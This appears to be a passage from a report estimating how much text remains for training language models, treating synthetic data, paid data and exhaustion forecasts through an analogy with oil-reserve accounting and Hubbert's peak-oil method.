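If a rare fact is missing from the synthetic data, neither the next model nor any later one can learn it. A fact that survives faces the same risk in the next generation. After ten generations, the chance that a given rare fact has disappeared is about 84%. Common facts appear too often to vanish this way.

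Real models lose rare material faster, because they make errors and developers often set them to avoid unlikely words. Su and colleagues, for example, limited each choice to the most probable tokens that together made up 90% of the probability. Rephrasing reduces the danger because the source document is in the prompt, so the model can reproduce a rare fact without having memorized it.

The main reply is that developers don't have to throw away the human text. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the old data at each generation with adding the new synthetic data to everything collected before. In a simple statistical model, replacement makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations. With accumulation, each new batch is a smaller part of the total, and its contribution to the error shrinks with the square of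 the generation number:

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6, or about 1.64

After ten generations, the error is ten times its original size if new synthetic data replaces the old data, but only 1.55 times if the data accumulates. With accumulation, it never exceeds 1.64 times, however many generations follow. The same contrast appeared in small language models. Even Shumailov and colleagues saw much less decline when they kept a tenth of the original data.

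Later evidence is mixed. Kang and colleagues cite work by Elvis Dohmatob and others in which a small model showed signs of collapse with only 1% synthetic data. In their own experiments, rewritten text did not cause this decline, but model-written textbooks often did, especially when the training budget was small. They studied only one generation, so they could not observe damage that builds up over several generations.

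A 2026 study in *npj Artificial Intelligence* tested a way to slow the decline by changing how models train. The method gives less weight to words that the model already predicts with great confidence, which leaves more weight for unusual ones (Parker, 2026, *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs*). It does not eliminate the problem, but models could tolerate a share of synthetic data more than 2.3 times as high before they showed signs of collapse.

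Model collapse is therefore a serious risk for a developer that trains repeatedly on unchecked model output and discards its human text, but it is a weak reason to expect synthetic data to fail in general. Developers still have a strong reason to keep their crawls from before 2022, which contain little AI text.

### Growth, manufacture or double counting

An estimator could treat synthetic data as growth in reserves, as a separate manufactured supply or as a second count of its source.

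Rewriting counts as reserve growth when it makes rejected text usable. A page that fails a quality filter because it is full of errors may contain facts found nowhere else, and a rewritten version becomes usable if it passes the filter and improves a model in a training test. The rewrite replaces the original, so only the rewritten tokens count. Su and colleagues rewrote 403 billion tokens into 336 billion. If the original pages had been outside the reserves, the increase would have been 336 billion tokens. But those pages were already part of Nemotron-CC's 4.4 trillion original tokens, so the rewriting added nothing to the total.

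Adding rewrites of text already in reserves to the stock is clearly double counting. If a forecaster applied the 3.4 rewritten tokens per original token to all 100 trillion usable tokens, the stock would appear to be 440 trillion. The forecast date would then be 1.7 years later, even though no new text had been found.

The error can spread from one company to another. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that NVIDIA used one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models for all the rewriting in a later version of its web dataset, including 2.1 trillion tokens made from its second-best tier of web pages. About 70% of the 12.5 trillion tokens used to train a separate model, *Motif 3* (2026), came from NVIDIA's public releases, which include that dataset. Adding up the companies' totals would count some web pages once as originals, again as NVIDIA's rewrites and a third time as Motif's data.

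Copied and checked data are better treated as a manufactured supply, because a developer can always generate more and there is no total to estimate. The estimator should instead report how much the developer can produce in a year, at what cost, and how much of the output passes a check. For copied text, the estimator should also name the teacher model, because the supply depends on continued access to that model and permission to train on its output.

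### The precedent of re-injected gas

Oil companies face a similar counting problem with natural gas. A field often produces gas along with its oil, and the company may pump the gas back into the rock to push out more oil. Years later it may recover the same gas and sell it. A careless accountant could count that gas both times it came to the surface.

Under the PRMS, a company can include re-injected gas in its reserves if it still owns the gas and has a mature, commercial plan to recover it. The company must subtract any gas it expects to lose in the process. Gas injected only for disposal doesn't count, and neither does gas that the company bought elsewhere for injection and later recovered.

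A developer that rephrases its own corpus is much like an oil company that re-injects its own gas. The developer should count the source text once, however many versions it makes. The oil company can count the extra oil that the gas pushes out, because that oil comes from the field. The developer's equivalent is anything more the model learns from the same pages, which belongs in the multiplier reported beside the reserves. Text from another company's model resembles purchased gas and should stay out of reserves.

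Unlike gas, which leaves the ground when it enters a pipeline and can therefore be metered, a source page remains in the corpus after a model rewrites it. Nothing in the new version shows its source, so developers would have to label synthetic text when they make it. Some already do. Su and colleagues list original and synthetic tokens separately, and Yandex divides its corpus into natural, semi-synthetic and fully synthetic text.

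| Data | Entry | Quantity to record |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrites of usable text | Multiplier beside the reserves | No new unique tokens |
| Rewrites that make rejected text usable | Reserve growth, after a training test | The rewritten tokens, with one version counted |
| Text from another company's model | Manufactured supply | Yearly output, cost and name of the teacher |
| Checked problems and solutions | Manufactured supply | Yearly output that passes, and cost |

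An estimator must not multiply the gain from rewriting by the full gain from repetition, since both reuse the same pages. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) measures a method's total effect. In its experiments, a model with 400 million parameters needed 8 billion tokens but had only 5%, 10% or 15% of that in human text. The researchers filled the gap by various methods, trained until each stopped helping, and compared the scores with those of a model trained entirely on unique text. They express the result as a recovery ratio, with the model trained on unique text set at 100%.

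### Data that people are paid to make

AI developers commission some of their training data, hiring doctors, lawyers and programmers to write difficult questions, solve problems step by step and correct a model's answers. Toloka's *how frontier labs build pre training datasets* calls specialised human-made data the fastest-growing category of training data over the past 18 months. Toloka sells such data, but other evidence also points to heavy spending. In July 2025 Reuters reported that Surge AI, which also supplies such data, had earned more than $1 billion in 2024 and its rival Scale AI $870 million.

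A billion dollars buys very little text. At an assumed $100 an hour, it pays for 10 million hours of expert work. An expert who writes ten words a minute produces about 750 tokens an hour:

10 million × 750 = 7.5 billion tokens

Data made to order costs about $133,000 per million tokens, six times the price in the *Bartz* settlement, and its total volume is less than 0.01% of the usable web. Developers pay this much because they can choose exactly what a model learns from it.

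An estimator should record data made to order as a yearly flow with a price, because there is no stock of it to run out. Hiring twice as many experts roughly doubles the flow, at least until qualified people become scarce and their rates rise. Once delivered, the text is ordinary human writing, and the developer can add it to its reserves.

Recordings used to train robots are another example. One company has trained its robot models on more than a million hours of human video, according to Lorica. Another turned about 1,900 hours of first-person footage into more than 18,000 hours of robot training data by mapping human movements onto robot bodies and inserting robot arms into the video. Under the rule for rewrites, the second company's accounts should show about 1,900 hours of source material. The recordings belong in a separate account from text.

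Developers also buy task environments, which are simulated workplaces, websites or software projects with assignments and a way to check the results. In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on these environments over the following year. An environment is more like equipment than a collection of text, because a model can make any number of attempts in it. The limits are computing power and the quality of the checks.

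Environments also wear out in a way text does not. Once a model passes a task 99 times in 100, each further attempt provides less than a tenth of a bit of information, and the developer needs harder tasks. An estimator should therefore assign each environment a useful life that depends on how quickly models improve, and include the cost of replacing it in the price of the supply.

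## How forecasts of exhaustion have fared

Geologists have forecast the exhaustion of oil for so long that many of their forecasts can now be checked. The first forecast for text was made only in 2022, but its deadline has already passed.

### Hubbert's 1956 method

The best-known oil forecast came from M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell. US output had doubled every 8.7 years between 1880 and 1930, and in the mid-1950s it was still rising. Hubbert (1956), in *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels*, reasoned that the production of any finite resource starts at zero and must eventually return to zero. The area under a curve of yearly production is the total amount ever produced. Anyone who knows that total can sketch the rest of the curve, because the remaining area is fixed.

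Hubbert based his total on a published estimate of 110 billion barrels under US land. He raised it to 130 billion because recovery methods had improved, and added 20 billion for offshore fields. The resulting total of 150 billion barrels included only oil that companies could produce "by methods now in use".

He then drew the curve by hand on a grid in which each rectangle stood for 25 billion barrels. The total of 150 billion barrels filled six rectangles, and past production had already filled a little more than two. Output was still rising, so the peak had to lie in the future, but the remaining area also had to cover a long decline. Hubbert found that the curve had to peak at about 1965. A rough calculation gives the same date. By the start of 1956 the country had produced 52.5 billion barrels, which was 22.5 billion less than half the total. At about 2.5 billion barrels a year, it would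 reach half in nine years.

Dividing the remaining 97.5 billion barrels of oil by 1955 output would have given a 40-year supply, but Hubbert expected output to start falling in ten years.

Hubbert also drew a second curve with a total of 200 billion barrels, in case his first estimate was too low. Raising the total by a third delayed the peak by only five years, to about 1970. He expected better recovery methods to spread too slowly to change the date of the peak, though they might make the later decline more gradual.

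### The logistic curve and the straight-line fit

Hubbert later replaced the hand-drawn curve with the logistic equation, which the Belgian demographer Pierre François Verhulst had devised in the nineteenth century:

P = kQ(1 − Q/U)

P is the quantity produced in a year, Q is total production so far and U is the ultimate recovery. The constant k is the yearly growth rate at the start, when Q is tiny compared with U. Production peaks at a rate of kU/4, when half of U has been produced, and then falls at the same pace as it rose.

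Dividing both sides by Q gives a straight line:

P/Q = k(1 − Q/U)

An analyst plots each year's P/Q against Q and draws a line through the points. The line meets the vertical axis at k and the horizontal axis at U. Suppose P/Q was 4.5% when a country had produced 50 billion barrels and 3% when it had produced 100 billion. The line falls by 1.5 percentage points for every 50 billion barrels, so it reaches zero at 200 billion. Output peaks at 3 billion barrels a year, when the country has produced 100 billion.

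This seemed to free Hubbert from relying on other geologists' totals. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *World peak oil production still years away* (2011), he had been uncomfortable with the guesswork in them and realised he could get the figure from production data. But the line gives the right total only if production follows a logistic curve. The result is also sensitive to small errors. If the second reading in the example were 3.2% instead of 3%, the estimated total would be 223 billion barrels. Oil & Gas Journal's *Learn strengths, weaknesses to understand Hubbert curve* warns that curves built before a peak are much less reliable than those built after one, and that some regions need more than one curve.

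### Was Hubbert right about the United States?

US oil output peaked in 1970 at 3.5 billion barrels, the year Hubbert had forecast using his larger total. By 2008 it had fallen to 1.8 billion. Output rose again after companies combined horizontal drilling with hydraulic fracturing, which cracks dense rock so that oil can flow out. It passed the 1970 record in 2018, when it reached 4.0 billion barrels. In 2025 it averaged a record 13.7 million barrels a day, according to *United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026* (2026) from the EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency. That is 5.0 billion barrels a year, 43% more than in 1970. The October edition of the EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) forecasts 13.9 million barrels a day for 2026 and 14.3 million for 2027.

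*M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory* (Deming, 2023) concludes that this recovery "effectively falsified" the theory. By 2021 the country had produced 239 billion barrels, 39 billion more than Hubbert's larger total. It has produced more than 4 billion barrels a year since then, so its cumulative production has probably now passed 255 billion.

Deming's stronger argument is that Hubbert had no good reason to expect a single peak. Hubbert acknowledged that a production curve could have several peaks, and his own paper included Illinois as an example. Illinois had an early oil boom based on surface geology, followed by about 25 years of decline. Explorers began using the seismograph there in 1937, and by 1940 output had reached a second, much higher peak. Hubbert's example of a single rise and fall was Ohio, but in 2019 Ohio produced more oil than at its peak in the 1890s.

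Deming is less fair in describing 200 billion barrels as an absolute upper limit. In 1956 Hubbert used the figure only to test how much an error in his total would matter. But he later committed himself to it, and in 1967 he still maintained that US recovery would not exceed 200 billion barrels.

Hubbert's defenders point to the decades after 1970. In Resilience's *M. King Hubbert's Lower 48 Prediction Revisited* (2006), the petroleum geologist Jeffrey Brown and a co-author applied the straight-line fit to the lower 48 states (all except Alaska and Hawaii), using only production from 1942 to 1970. The fit gave an ultimate recovery of 196 billion barrels. It implied that the states would produce 78.5 billion barrels between 1970 and 2004, and they produced 79.5 billion, about 1% more.

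But the same fit implied that the lower 48 states would produce only about 21 billion barrels after 2004. At the 2025 rate, the United States produces that much in a little over four years. The fit described one period of drilling very well, but Brown could not have known from the production data that another was about to begin.

Accounts also differ on how closely US output followed Hubbert's original curve. AAPG Explorer, the magazine of the American Association of Petroleum Geologists, describes output from 1985 to 2000 as slightly above the forecast, largely because of Alaska and deep offshore fields. In IEEE Spectrum's *Peak Oil, a Specimen Case of Apocalypic Thinking*, the energy scholar Vaclav Smil writes that by 2000 output was 2.3 times the forecast. The two sources probably used different curves, since Hubbert's lower estimate of total recoverable oil implies a much steeper decline.

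Hubbert correctly predicted the date of the first peak but misjudged the total amount of recoverable oil, because he based his estimate on the production methods of 1956, which later changed.

Some of his critics were wrong in the other direction. Resilience's *Our Petroleum Predicament* lists rival estimates of US ultimate recovery from the early 1960s, including 650 billion barrels from two USGS scientists and as much as 1,000 billion implied by one of them, Vincent McKelvey. Sixty years later, the country has produced well under half of the lower figure. Richard Gonzalez, an industry economist, came closer in 1957 when he called a government figure of 300 billion reasonable. At the present rate, cumulative production will pass that in the mid-2030s.

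### Nehring's test on two old basins

Defenders and critics of Hubbert's method can both find support in the history of a single country. Richard Nehring, an oil-supply analyst, tested the method more systematically by applying it to the San Joaquin Valley in California and the Permian Basin in Texas and New Mexico, using the data available in 1964, 1982 and 2000. *Two basins show Hubbert's method underestimates future oil production* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2006) describes the procedure.

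For each date, Nehring plotted the running total of oil discovered. This curve flattens as discoveries dwindle, and the level where it would become horizontal is the estimate of ultimate recovery. He made one estimate from the discoveries as reported and a second with Hubbert's correction, which raises the reported sizes of recent finds because first reports are usually too low. He then projected production to 2020, assuming it peaks when about half the oil has been extracted.

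| Basin | Estimate from 1964 data | From 1982 data | From 2000 data |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Joaquin Valley | 8.0–9.5 | 11.9–12.1 | 16.1–16.2 |
| Permian Basin | 19.0–27.5 | 28.5–30.5 | 35.8–37.5 |

The figures are in billions of barrels, and the higher figure in each pair includes the correction. The uncorrected figure for the San Joaquin Valley doubled in 36 years and the Permian's rose by 88%. These estimates should have been easy, because explorers had made most of the big discoveries in both basins long before 1964.

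The production forecasts were worse. In 2000 the San Joaquin Valley produced 218 million barrels, whereas forecasts based on 1964 data ranged from 16 million to 41 million. The valley's output nearly doubled between 1974 and 1982, as companies heated its thick oil to make it flow, although output had been slipping since the 1950s and by Hubbert's reasoning had to keep falling. The Permian produced 333 million barrels in 2000, compared with forecasts of 59 million to 175 million from the 1964 data. Six of Nehring's forecasts used data from before a basin's peak. None of the six predicted the peak, and five indicated that it had already happened.

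Ultimate recovery was again the faulty input. Nehring (2006), in *How Hubbert method fails to predict oil production in the Permian Basin*, calculates that the basin's known oil grew by 17.7 billion barrels between 1964 and 2000. New fields supplied only 1.6 billion of that. Fields discovered by 1950 supplied 14.6 billion, of which Hubbert's correction allowed for 2.2 billion. In the San Joaquin Valley, old fields accounted for 98% of the growth. A curve of new discoveries does not predict this growth in old fields, which is called reserve growth.

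Even the forecasts based on data from 2000 soon failed. They implied that the Permian would produce between 99 million and 155 million barrels in 2020. The EIA expects the region to average 6.8 million barrels a day in 2026, or about 2.5 billion that year. The agency may draw the region's boundary slightly differently, but that cannot explain a gap of at least sixteenfold. Nehring himself expected the basin's known oil to grow by about 4.8 billion barrels between 2000 and 2020, an amount the region now produces in about two years.

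Some of Hubbert's supporters reply that the method was meant for conventional oil. Nehring (2006), in *Post-Hubbert challenge is to find new methods to predict production, EUR*, concedes that it would have worked fairly well after 1964 if one left out steam-heated heavy oil and the output from injection and closer drilling. But he writes that this defence saves the method only "by destroying its relevance", because by then these sources supplied most of the new reserves and refineries could use the oil just as well.

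Nehring's results also need some care, because the two basins are among the five largest US oil provinces and contain many giant fields, which tend to grow much more than small ones. In 2025 the energy-policy group EPRINC reissued his figures before a congressional hearing on leasing more public land for energy production. The figures show the errors of one method in two unusually rich places, but EPRINC's *History of Oil Production Forecasts Shows Consistent Underestimate* (2025) presents them as evidence about oil forecasts in general.

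### Forecasts of a world peak

Hubbert also forecast in 1956 that world oil output would peak in about 2000, based on an ultimate recovery of 1,250 billion barrels. He had started from an estimate that allowed 155 billion barrels for the Middle East, but discoveries made within a few years forced him to raise that figure to 375 billion.

In 1998 the geologists Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère used a bell-shaped curve to predict that world oil output would peak shortly after 2000 and then fall irreversibly. Kenneth Deffeyes, a former colleague of Hubbert's, put the peak at Thanksgiving Day, 24 November 2005. Brown and his co-author thought the accuracy of the fit for the lower 48 states was a good reason to trust Deffeyes's forecast.

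World oil output was nearly 14% higher in 2018 than in 2005. Smil attributes much of the increase to US shale, so the world forecasts failed partly for the same reason as the national one: they left out oil that new methods would soon make profitable. The forecasters should perhaps have expected this, because Deming (2000), in *Oil*, had pointed out that estimates of the world's conventional oil had grown faster than the world had used it over the previous fifty years. Anyone who treats the latest estimate as final during such a period will forecast the peak too early.

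Hubbert's method did better in a simulation by Sterman and Richardson (1983). *An Experiment To Evaluate Methods For Estimating Fossil Fuel Resources* tested it on data from a computer model of the world's oil, alongside the USGS method, which reasons by analogy from explored regions to unexplored ones. Hubbert's method could produce an accurate total as early as twenty years before the peak, while the USGS method gave totals that were too high. Hubbert's method can therefore work in principle, but how far the result applies to real forecasts depends on how closely the simulated industry resembles the real one.

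### Epoch AI's model of demand

Hubbert had to estimate how fast companies would extract the oil, whereas anyone forecasting when text will run out has to estimate how large the biggest training dataset will become. Villalobos and colleagues made this estimate in two ways for their 2024 forecast.

The first projection assumes that the historical growth of 2.4 times a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.0) continues. Starting from about 10 trillion tokens in 2024, the trend passes 1,000 trillion before the end of the decade.

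The second projection starts from computing power. Villalobos and colleagues took an earlier forecast of the largest affordable training run and converted it into tokens using the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. The projection follows the historical trend until about 2030 and then slows, because chips, electricity and money are limited. The computing forecast is still generous, and includes scenarios in which developers spend up to 1% of the world's economic output on training.

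They then gave the projections equal weight by averaging probabilities:

F(D) = ½ [F₁(D) + F₂(D)]

F₁(D) is the probability, under the historical trend, that the largest dataset in a given year is no bigger than D. F₂(D) is the same probability under the computing projection. If they are 60% and 80%, averaging them gives a combined probability of 70%. Averaging the probabilities preserves the disagreement between the projections, which averaging two dates would hide.

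The combined projection has training datasets reaching the estimated stock in 2028, at about 400 trillion effective tokens, with a published range of 2026 to 2032. A training run of that size would take 5 × 10²⁸ operations. If developers overtrain their models, using five times the standard ratio of tokens to parameters, they would reach the limit about a year earlier.

These dates are too late because the historical trend and the stock treat repetition differently. The trend counts each dataset once, however many times developers train on it, but the stock includes an allowance for repetition of about a factor of three. Comparing the trend in unique tokens with a stock of unique tokens moves the crossing about 15 months earlier. The computing projection does not have this problem because it estimates all the tokens a model processes, including repeats.

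### Why the date moved from 2024 to 2028

Epoch AI's first forecast was much more alarming. *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) predicted that developers would exhaust high-quality text before 2026 and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050.

| Stock | Median date from past growth | Median date from computing power |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality text, 2022 forecast | Mid-2024 | Early 2024 |
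| Low-quality text, 2022 forecast | 2032 | 2040 |
| Usable public text, 2024 forecast | 2028 (both projections combined) | 2028 (both projections combined) |

The median for the better text therefore moved back by about three and a half to four years. Two changes in the estimate of the stock account for most of that. Treating carefully filtered web pages as high-quality text raised the estimate fivefold, and allowing for repeated training raised it about threefold more. With demand growing by a factor of 2.4 a year, the delay from each is:

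ln 5 ÷ ln 2.4 = 1.8 years

ln 3 ÷ ln 2.4 = 1.3 years

Together they add 3.1 years, or at least four-fifths of the change. This division is approximate because the two forecasts also differ in scope. The summary of the 2022 forecast describes its stock as English text, whereas the later forecast covers the whole indexed web.

The estimate rose because analysts reassessed data they already knew about, as happened with Nehring's old oil fields. The 2022 forecast defined high-quality text as the kind that developers commonly used for training. Hubbert had similarly counted only oil that existing methods could produce, and both definitions became outdated when practices changed.

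The 2024 date is also earlier than either of the 2022 dates for low-quality text. The revised forecast replaced the separate stocks of high-quality and low-quality text with a single stock that excludes most web text as unusable, so calling the change simply a postponement would be misleading.

Villalobos and colleagues called the assumptions of their first forecast "unrealistic" because it allowed for no major improvement in how efficiently models learn from data. After polling the team, they put the chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training runs by 2040 at about 20%. Yet their 90% intervals for when high-quality text would run out ran from early 2023 to late 2025, and the entire range forecast in 2024 falls later. The first intervals accounted for errors in the inputs but not for a change in the definition of usable text.

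### The forecasts against recent datasets

Some developers publish the size of their training data, which allows a partial check. The table compares disclosed totals with Epoch AI's historical trend, starting from 10 trillion tokens in 2024. All figures are in trillions of tokens.

| Model | Year | Disclosed pretraining tokens | Historical trend for that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 2024 | 15 | 10 |
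| Qwen3 | 2025 | 36 | 24 |
| Apertus | 2025 | 15 | 24 |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | 2026 | 30 | 58 |
| Trinity Large | 2026 | 17 | 58 |
| Motif 3 | 2026 | 12.5 | 58 |

The 2022 forecast was more accurate about demand than its reputation suggests. Dividing the 2024 stock of 300 trillion effective tokens by the fivefold and threefold increases gives about 20 trillion, roughly what the first forecast would have counted as high-quality text. Llama 3's training dataset came close to that size in 2024, and Qwen3's exceeded it in 2025, even if some of Qwen3's text was synthetic or repeated. Datasets reached the size of the stock as Epoch AI first measured it at about the predicted time. But developers did not run out, because they could use much more of the web than the forecast assumed.

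A defender could say the forecast was right about books, news and other edited text, much as Hubbert's supporters say he was right about conventional oil. Nehring's reply applies here because a developer needs text that improves a model, and filtered web pages do that.

It is too early to judge the 2024 forecast. The first year of its range is almost over, and the largest total in the table is about an eighth of the estimated stock. The largest disclosed dataset grew 2.4-fold in about a year, from Llama 3 to Qwen3, but none of the 2026 models in the table matched Qwen3. MAI-Thinking-1's 30 trillion tokens are fewer than the 35 trillion expected even at the low end of the range for historical growth.

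This apparent slowdown is weak evidence, because the companies with the strongest models do not publish their dataset sizes. OpenAI did not report a figure for GPT-4, nor did Google for Gemini Ultra. Villalobos and colleagues had to infer one from an estimated 5 × 10²⁵ operations of training:

√(20 × 5 × 10²⁵ ÷ 6) = about 13 trillion tokens

That calculation assumes 20 tokens per parameter. If the developers used 100, the result would be 29 trillion tokens. One of the leading companies could already have a dataset of 60 trillion or even 100 trillion tokens that doesn't appear in any public record.

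If the largest dataset at the end of 2026 is 36 trillion tokens and growth then returns to 2.4 times a year, the largest dataset would reach 300 trillion tokens in the spring of 2029. At 1.5 times a year, it would reach that size in early 2032. Both dates fall within the published range.

Even if a forecast gets the date of exhaustion right, progress may not slow. Hubbert wrote that the country need not run short of fuel after oil output peaked, because it could turn to other sources, and he thought nuclear power the most promising. Villalobos and colleagues similarly expect developers to get past the limit on public text with synthetic data, other kinds of data and better training methods. They cite an estimate that better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given performance by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, though nobody knows how much of that reduction comes from needing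 less data.

### What the oil record supports

Oil forecasters have often underestimated the total, and so did the first forecast for text. In each case, the analyst assumed that the methods of the day would not change. This is a good reason to extend the upper end of an estimate of usable text beyond what current filters and licences allow. In Nehring's two basins, estimates made from reported discoveries roughly doubled over 36 years. The estimate for text grew about fifteenfold in two years, but most of that growth came from accepting filtered web pages as good training text and allowing for repetition, and neither change can happen again.

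The record is a much weaker reason to raise the central estimate. People remember the failed predictions of a peak and tend to forget the geologists who expected 650 billion or 1,000 billion barrels from the United States. The evidence on text is also mixed. The best English pipelines keep about 8% of the raw text in Common Crawl, less than Epoch AI assumed, and a court ruling could remove a large amount of text from the stock at once.

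Supply also does not always grow in time. US output fell for 38 years before shale reversed the trend, far longer than any AI developer can wait. In the San Joaquin Valley, output dropped by 30% between 1985 and 2004 while estimates of its recoverable oil rose. Alaska's production also declined for decades, and EIA (2026) attributes its present recovery to two projects on the North Slope. In each place, growth depended on finding a method that worked in the local rock at a price buyers would pay. There is no guarantee of an equivalent for text, because the largest untapped sources of data may be poor substitutes for prose.

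Use can also decline for reasons other than scarcity. Deming cites Pennsylvania's production of anthracite, a hard coal, which rose and fell in an almost perfect Hubbert curve. Production fell because customers stopped wanting the coal, while plenty remained in the ground. Training datasets may likewise stop growing because text is short, or because developers get better returns from spending their computing power on reinforcement learning. Dataset sizes alone cannot distinguish between the two. Better evidence of a shortage would be developers paying more for ordinary text, relaxing their filters and repeating their data more often.

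## A worked reserve statement for text

Before an oil company states its reserves, it has to set a date, a unit and the share of the oil it is entitled to. Anyone estimating the stock of text has to make the same decisions. The statement below is an illustrative calculation made for this report, using published figures where they exist and guesses elsewhere.

This statement is dated 5 December 2026, and its user is an imaginary large US developer that owns no social network, video site or search engine. The unit is a trillion unique tokens, at about four bytes of text per token. The statement has to fix the size of a token because tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, give different counts for the same text. *Motif 3* reports 12.5 trillion tokens, but the count would be more than 15 trillion with any of the tokenizers that Motif's was compared with, because Motif's can merge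 several words into one token.

| Source | Class | Low | Best | High | Chance of commerciality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered web text in use | Reserves | 7 | 11 | 14 | – |
| Bought and licensed books | Reserves | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | – |
| PDFs and scans | Reserves | 1 | 3 | 5 | – |
| **Total reserves** | | **8.1** | **14.3** | **19.7** | – |
| Lower-grade web text | Contingent resources | 2 | 10 | 27 | 60% |
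| Transcribed speech | Contingent resources | 0.3 | 1.5 | 6 | 30% |
| Private posts | Contingent resources | 6 | 13 | 50 | 2% |
| Web pages not yet collected | Prospective resources | 4 | 30 | 100 | 45% |
| Undigitised archives | Prospective resources | 0.2 | 1 | 10 | 5% |
| Synthetic data | Manufactured supply | – | 8 a year | – | – |

All the percentages are guesses. The reserve rows assume that training on lawfully acquired text is fair use, which US courts have not settled. The synthetic line assumes that the developer generates as much text each year as DatologyAI made for Trinity Large. This synthetic text does not count towards the unique tokens.

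The statement also needs a separate entry for effective tokens. By Chai and Xiong's measurements, two passes over the best estimate of reserves would be worth 27 trillion to 29 trillion fresh tokens. Five passes, with each repeated token worth half a fresh one on average, would be worth 43 trillion.

### Where the quantities come from

The web rows are based mainly on Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives unusually detailed counts for a US developer's corpus. The company started with 245 billion raw pages from Common Crawl and commercial suppliers, and removing exact copies left 97 billion. The English part of these held 111 trillion tokens. Removing near-copies reduced that to 52.7 trillion, simple quality rules then reduced it to 19.5 trillion, and trained classifiers to 9.7 trillion.

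The final figure is 8.8% of the 111 trillion, close to the 8% that RefinedWeb and Nemotron-CC suggest for English. It is also 18.5% of the text left after removing near-copies, within the 10% to 40% that Villalobos and colleagues assume for deduplicated text.

The best estimate for web text in use is 11 trillion tokens, which includes the 1.7 trillion tokens of multilingual web text in Beam's training mix. The low estimate counts only the general English and multilingual web text in that mix, and the high estimate assumes a multilingual collection the size of FineWeb2. A real developer could count its own files exactly, so this range reflects only what an outsider doesn't know.

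For lower-grade text, the best estimate is the 9.8 trillion tokens that passed Reflection AI's rules but failed its classifiers. The high estimate assumes that 70% of deduplicated text is usable, the share that Su and colleagues graded as medium quality or better. The low estimate is based on the 1.8 trillion tokens of technical text that Reflection AI kept but standard filters would have rejected.

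A 60% chance of development seems reasonable because longer training runs favour looser filters. In Reflection AI's tests, the smallest models did best with the top three of twenty quality levels, and the largest with the top six. The company kept nine for Beam, whose training run was much longer than any of the tests.

Developers rarely publish how many books they have bought or licensed, so for the book row we assume about 2 million, with a range of 700,000 to 5 million, at 141,500 tokens each. The best estimate for PDFs comes from Hugging Face's 3-trillion-token collection. The low estimate allows for overlap with the web row and for transcription errors. Reflection AI found that its transcription model sometimes repeated a phrase endlessly or produced text from an empty page, so a count taken before these errors are removed would include words that no document contains.

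Ten years of YouTube uploads could contain at most about 30 trillion tokens of speech. The speech row is based on between 1% and 20% of this being distinct and useful, with a best estimate of 5%. The developer would also need permission, so the chance of commerciality is only 30%.

The private row covers the 125 trillion tokens that Villalobos and colleagues estimate for Facebook, Instagram and Twitter, with 5% to 40% counted as usable. It excludes messages and email because an outside developer could not recover them. Email alone would add about 625 trillion tokens a year if, as Villalobos and colleagues assume, a tenth of emails are unique and average 50 words.

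For pages not yet collected, the estimator has to multiply two uncertain numbers, the size of the indexed web and the share that survives cleaning. Klett, Attanasi and colleagues (2011), in *New U.S. Geological Survey Method for the Assessment of Reserve Growth*, describe the equivalent calculation for oil. They assign one probability distribution to the oil in place and another to the recoverable share, then combine the two statistically.

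The published 95% range for the indexed web implies low and high estimates of about 205 trillion and 1,270 trillion tokens. If the surviving share is between 5% and 13%, multiplying the low figures gives 10 trillion tokens and multiplying the high figures gives 165 trillion. But both inputs are unlikely to be at the same extreme. Combining them as independent lognormal distributions (bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale) gives about 15 trillion to 115 trillion. Subtracting the 11 trillion already in use gives the row's range of roughly 4 trillion to 100 trillion.

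The estimates in the archive row are the weakest. Their unit of comparison is Harvard's collection of scanned books, which contains 0.24 trillion tokens. The low estimate is equivalent to about one more collection of that size, the best estimate to about four, and the high estimate to about forty.

### Adding rows within a class

Adding the low estimates usually gives a total that is too low. Suppose two invented rows are independent, and each is equally likely to hold any whole number of trillions of tokens from 1 to 10. Each has a 90% chance of holding at least 2 trillion, so the low estimates add up to 4 trillion. But the two rows together have a 90% chance of holding at least 6 trillion.

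Only three of the 100 equally likely combinations give a total below 4 trillion: 1 and 1, 1 and 2, and 2 and 1. The chance of reaching 4 trillion is therefore 97%. The total with a 90% chance of being reached is 6 trillion. The high estimates add up to 20 trillion, but the total with a 10% chance of being reached is only 17 trillion. One row often makes up for a shortfall in the other, which oil analysts call the portfolio effect.

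The effect disappears if the rows are perfectly correlated. When both hold 1 trillion in the same cases, the total falls short of 4 trillion exactly 10% of the time.

A copyright ruling falls between these extremes. If each invented row also has an 8% chance of losing all its text to an adverse ruling, its low estimate drops to 1 trillion.

| How the rulings work | Total with a 90% chance |
|---|---|
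| Low estimates added, ignoring the portfolio effect | 2 trillion |
| A separate, independent ruling for each row | 4 trillion |
| One ruling that covers both rows | 3 trillion |

A shared ruling therefore removes half of the benefit in this example. If the ruling had more than a 10% chance of happening, the total with a 90% chance of being met or exceeded would be zero, and adding more rows covered by the same ruling would not raise it.

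The statement adds its rows directly, as the PRMS of the Society of Petroleum Engineers recommends for published totals that combine several projects. The PRMS warns that this may make the low total very conservative and the high total very optimistic. If the three reserve rows were independent, the low total would be nearly 10 trillion tokens instead of 8.1 trillion. But the rows are not independent, because web pages, PDFs and bought books all depend on how the courts apply fair use.

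Rather than widen the quantity ranges to allow for a ruling, an estimator should prepare the statement twice, once for each outcome.

### Why the classes should not be added together

The best estimates in all three classes add up to 70 trillion tokens. Multiplying each contingent or prospective row by its chance of commerciality before adding reduces the total to 35 trillion. The 70 trillion figure overstates the developer's stock because it gives private posts, which the developer has a 2% chance of obtaining, the same weight as text already on its servers.

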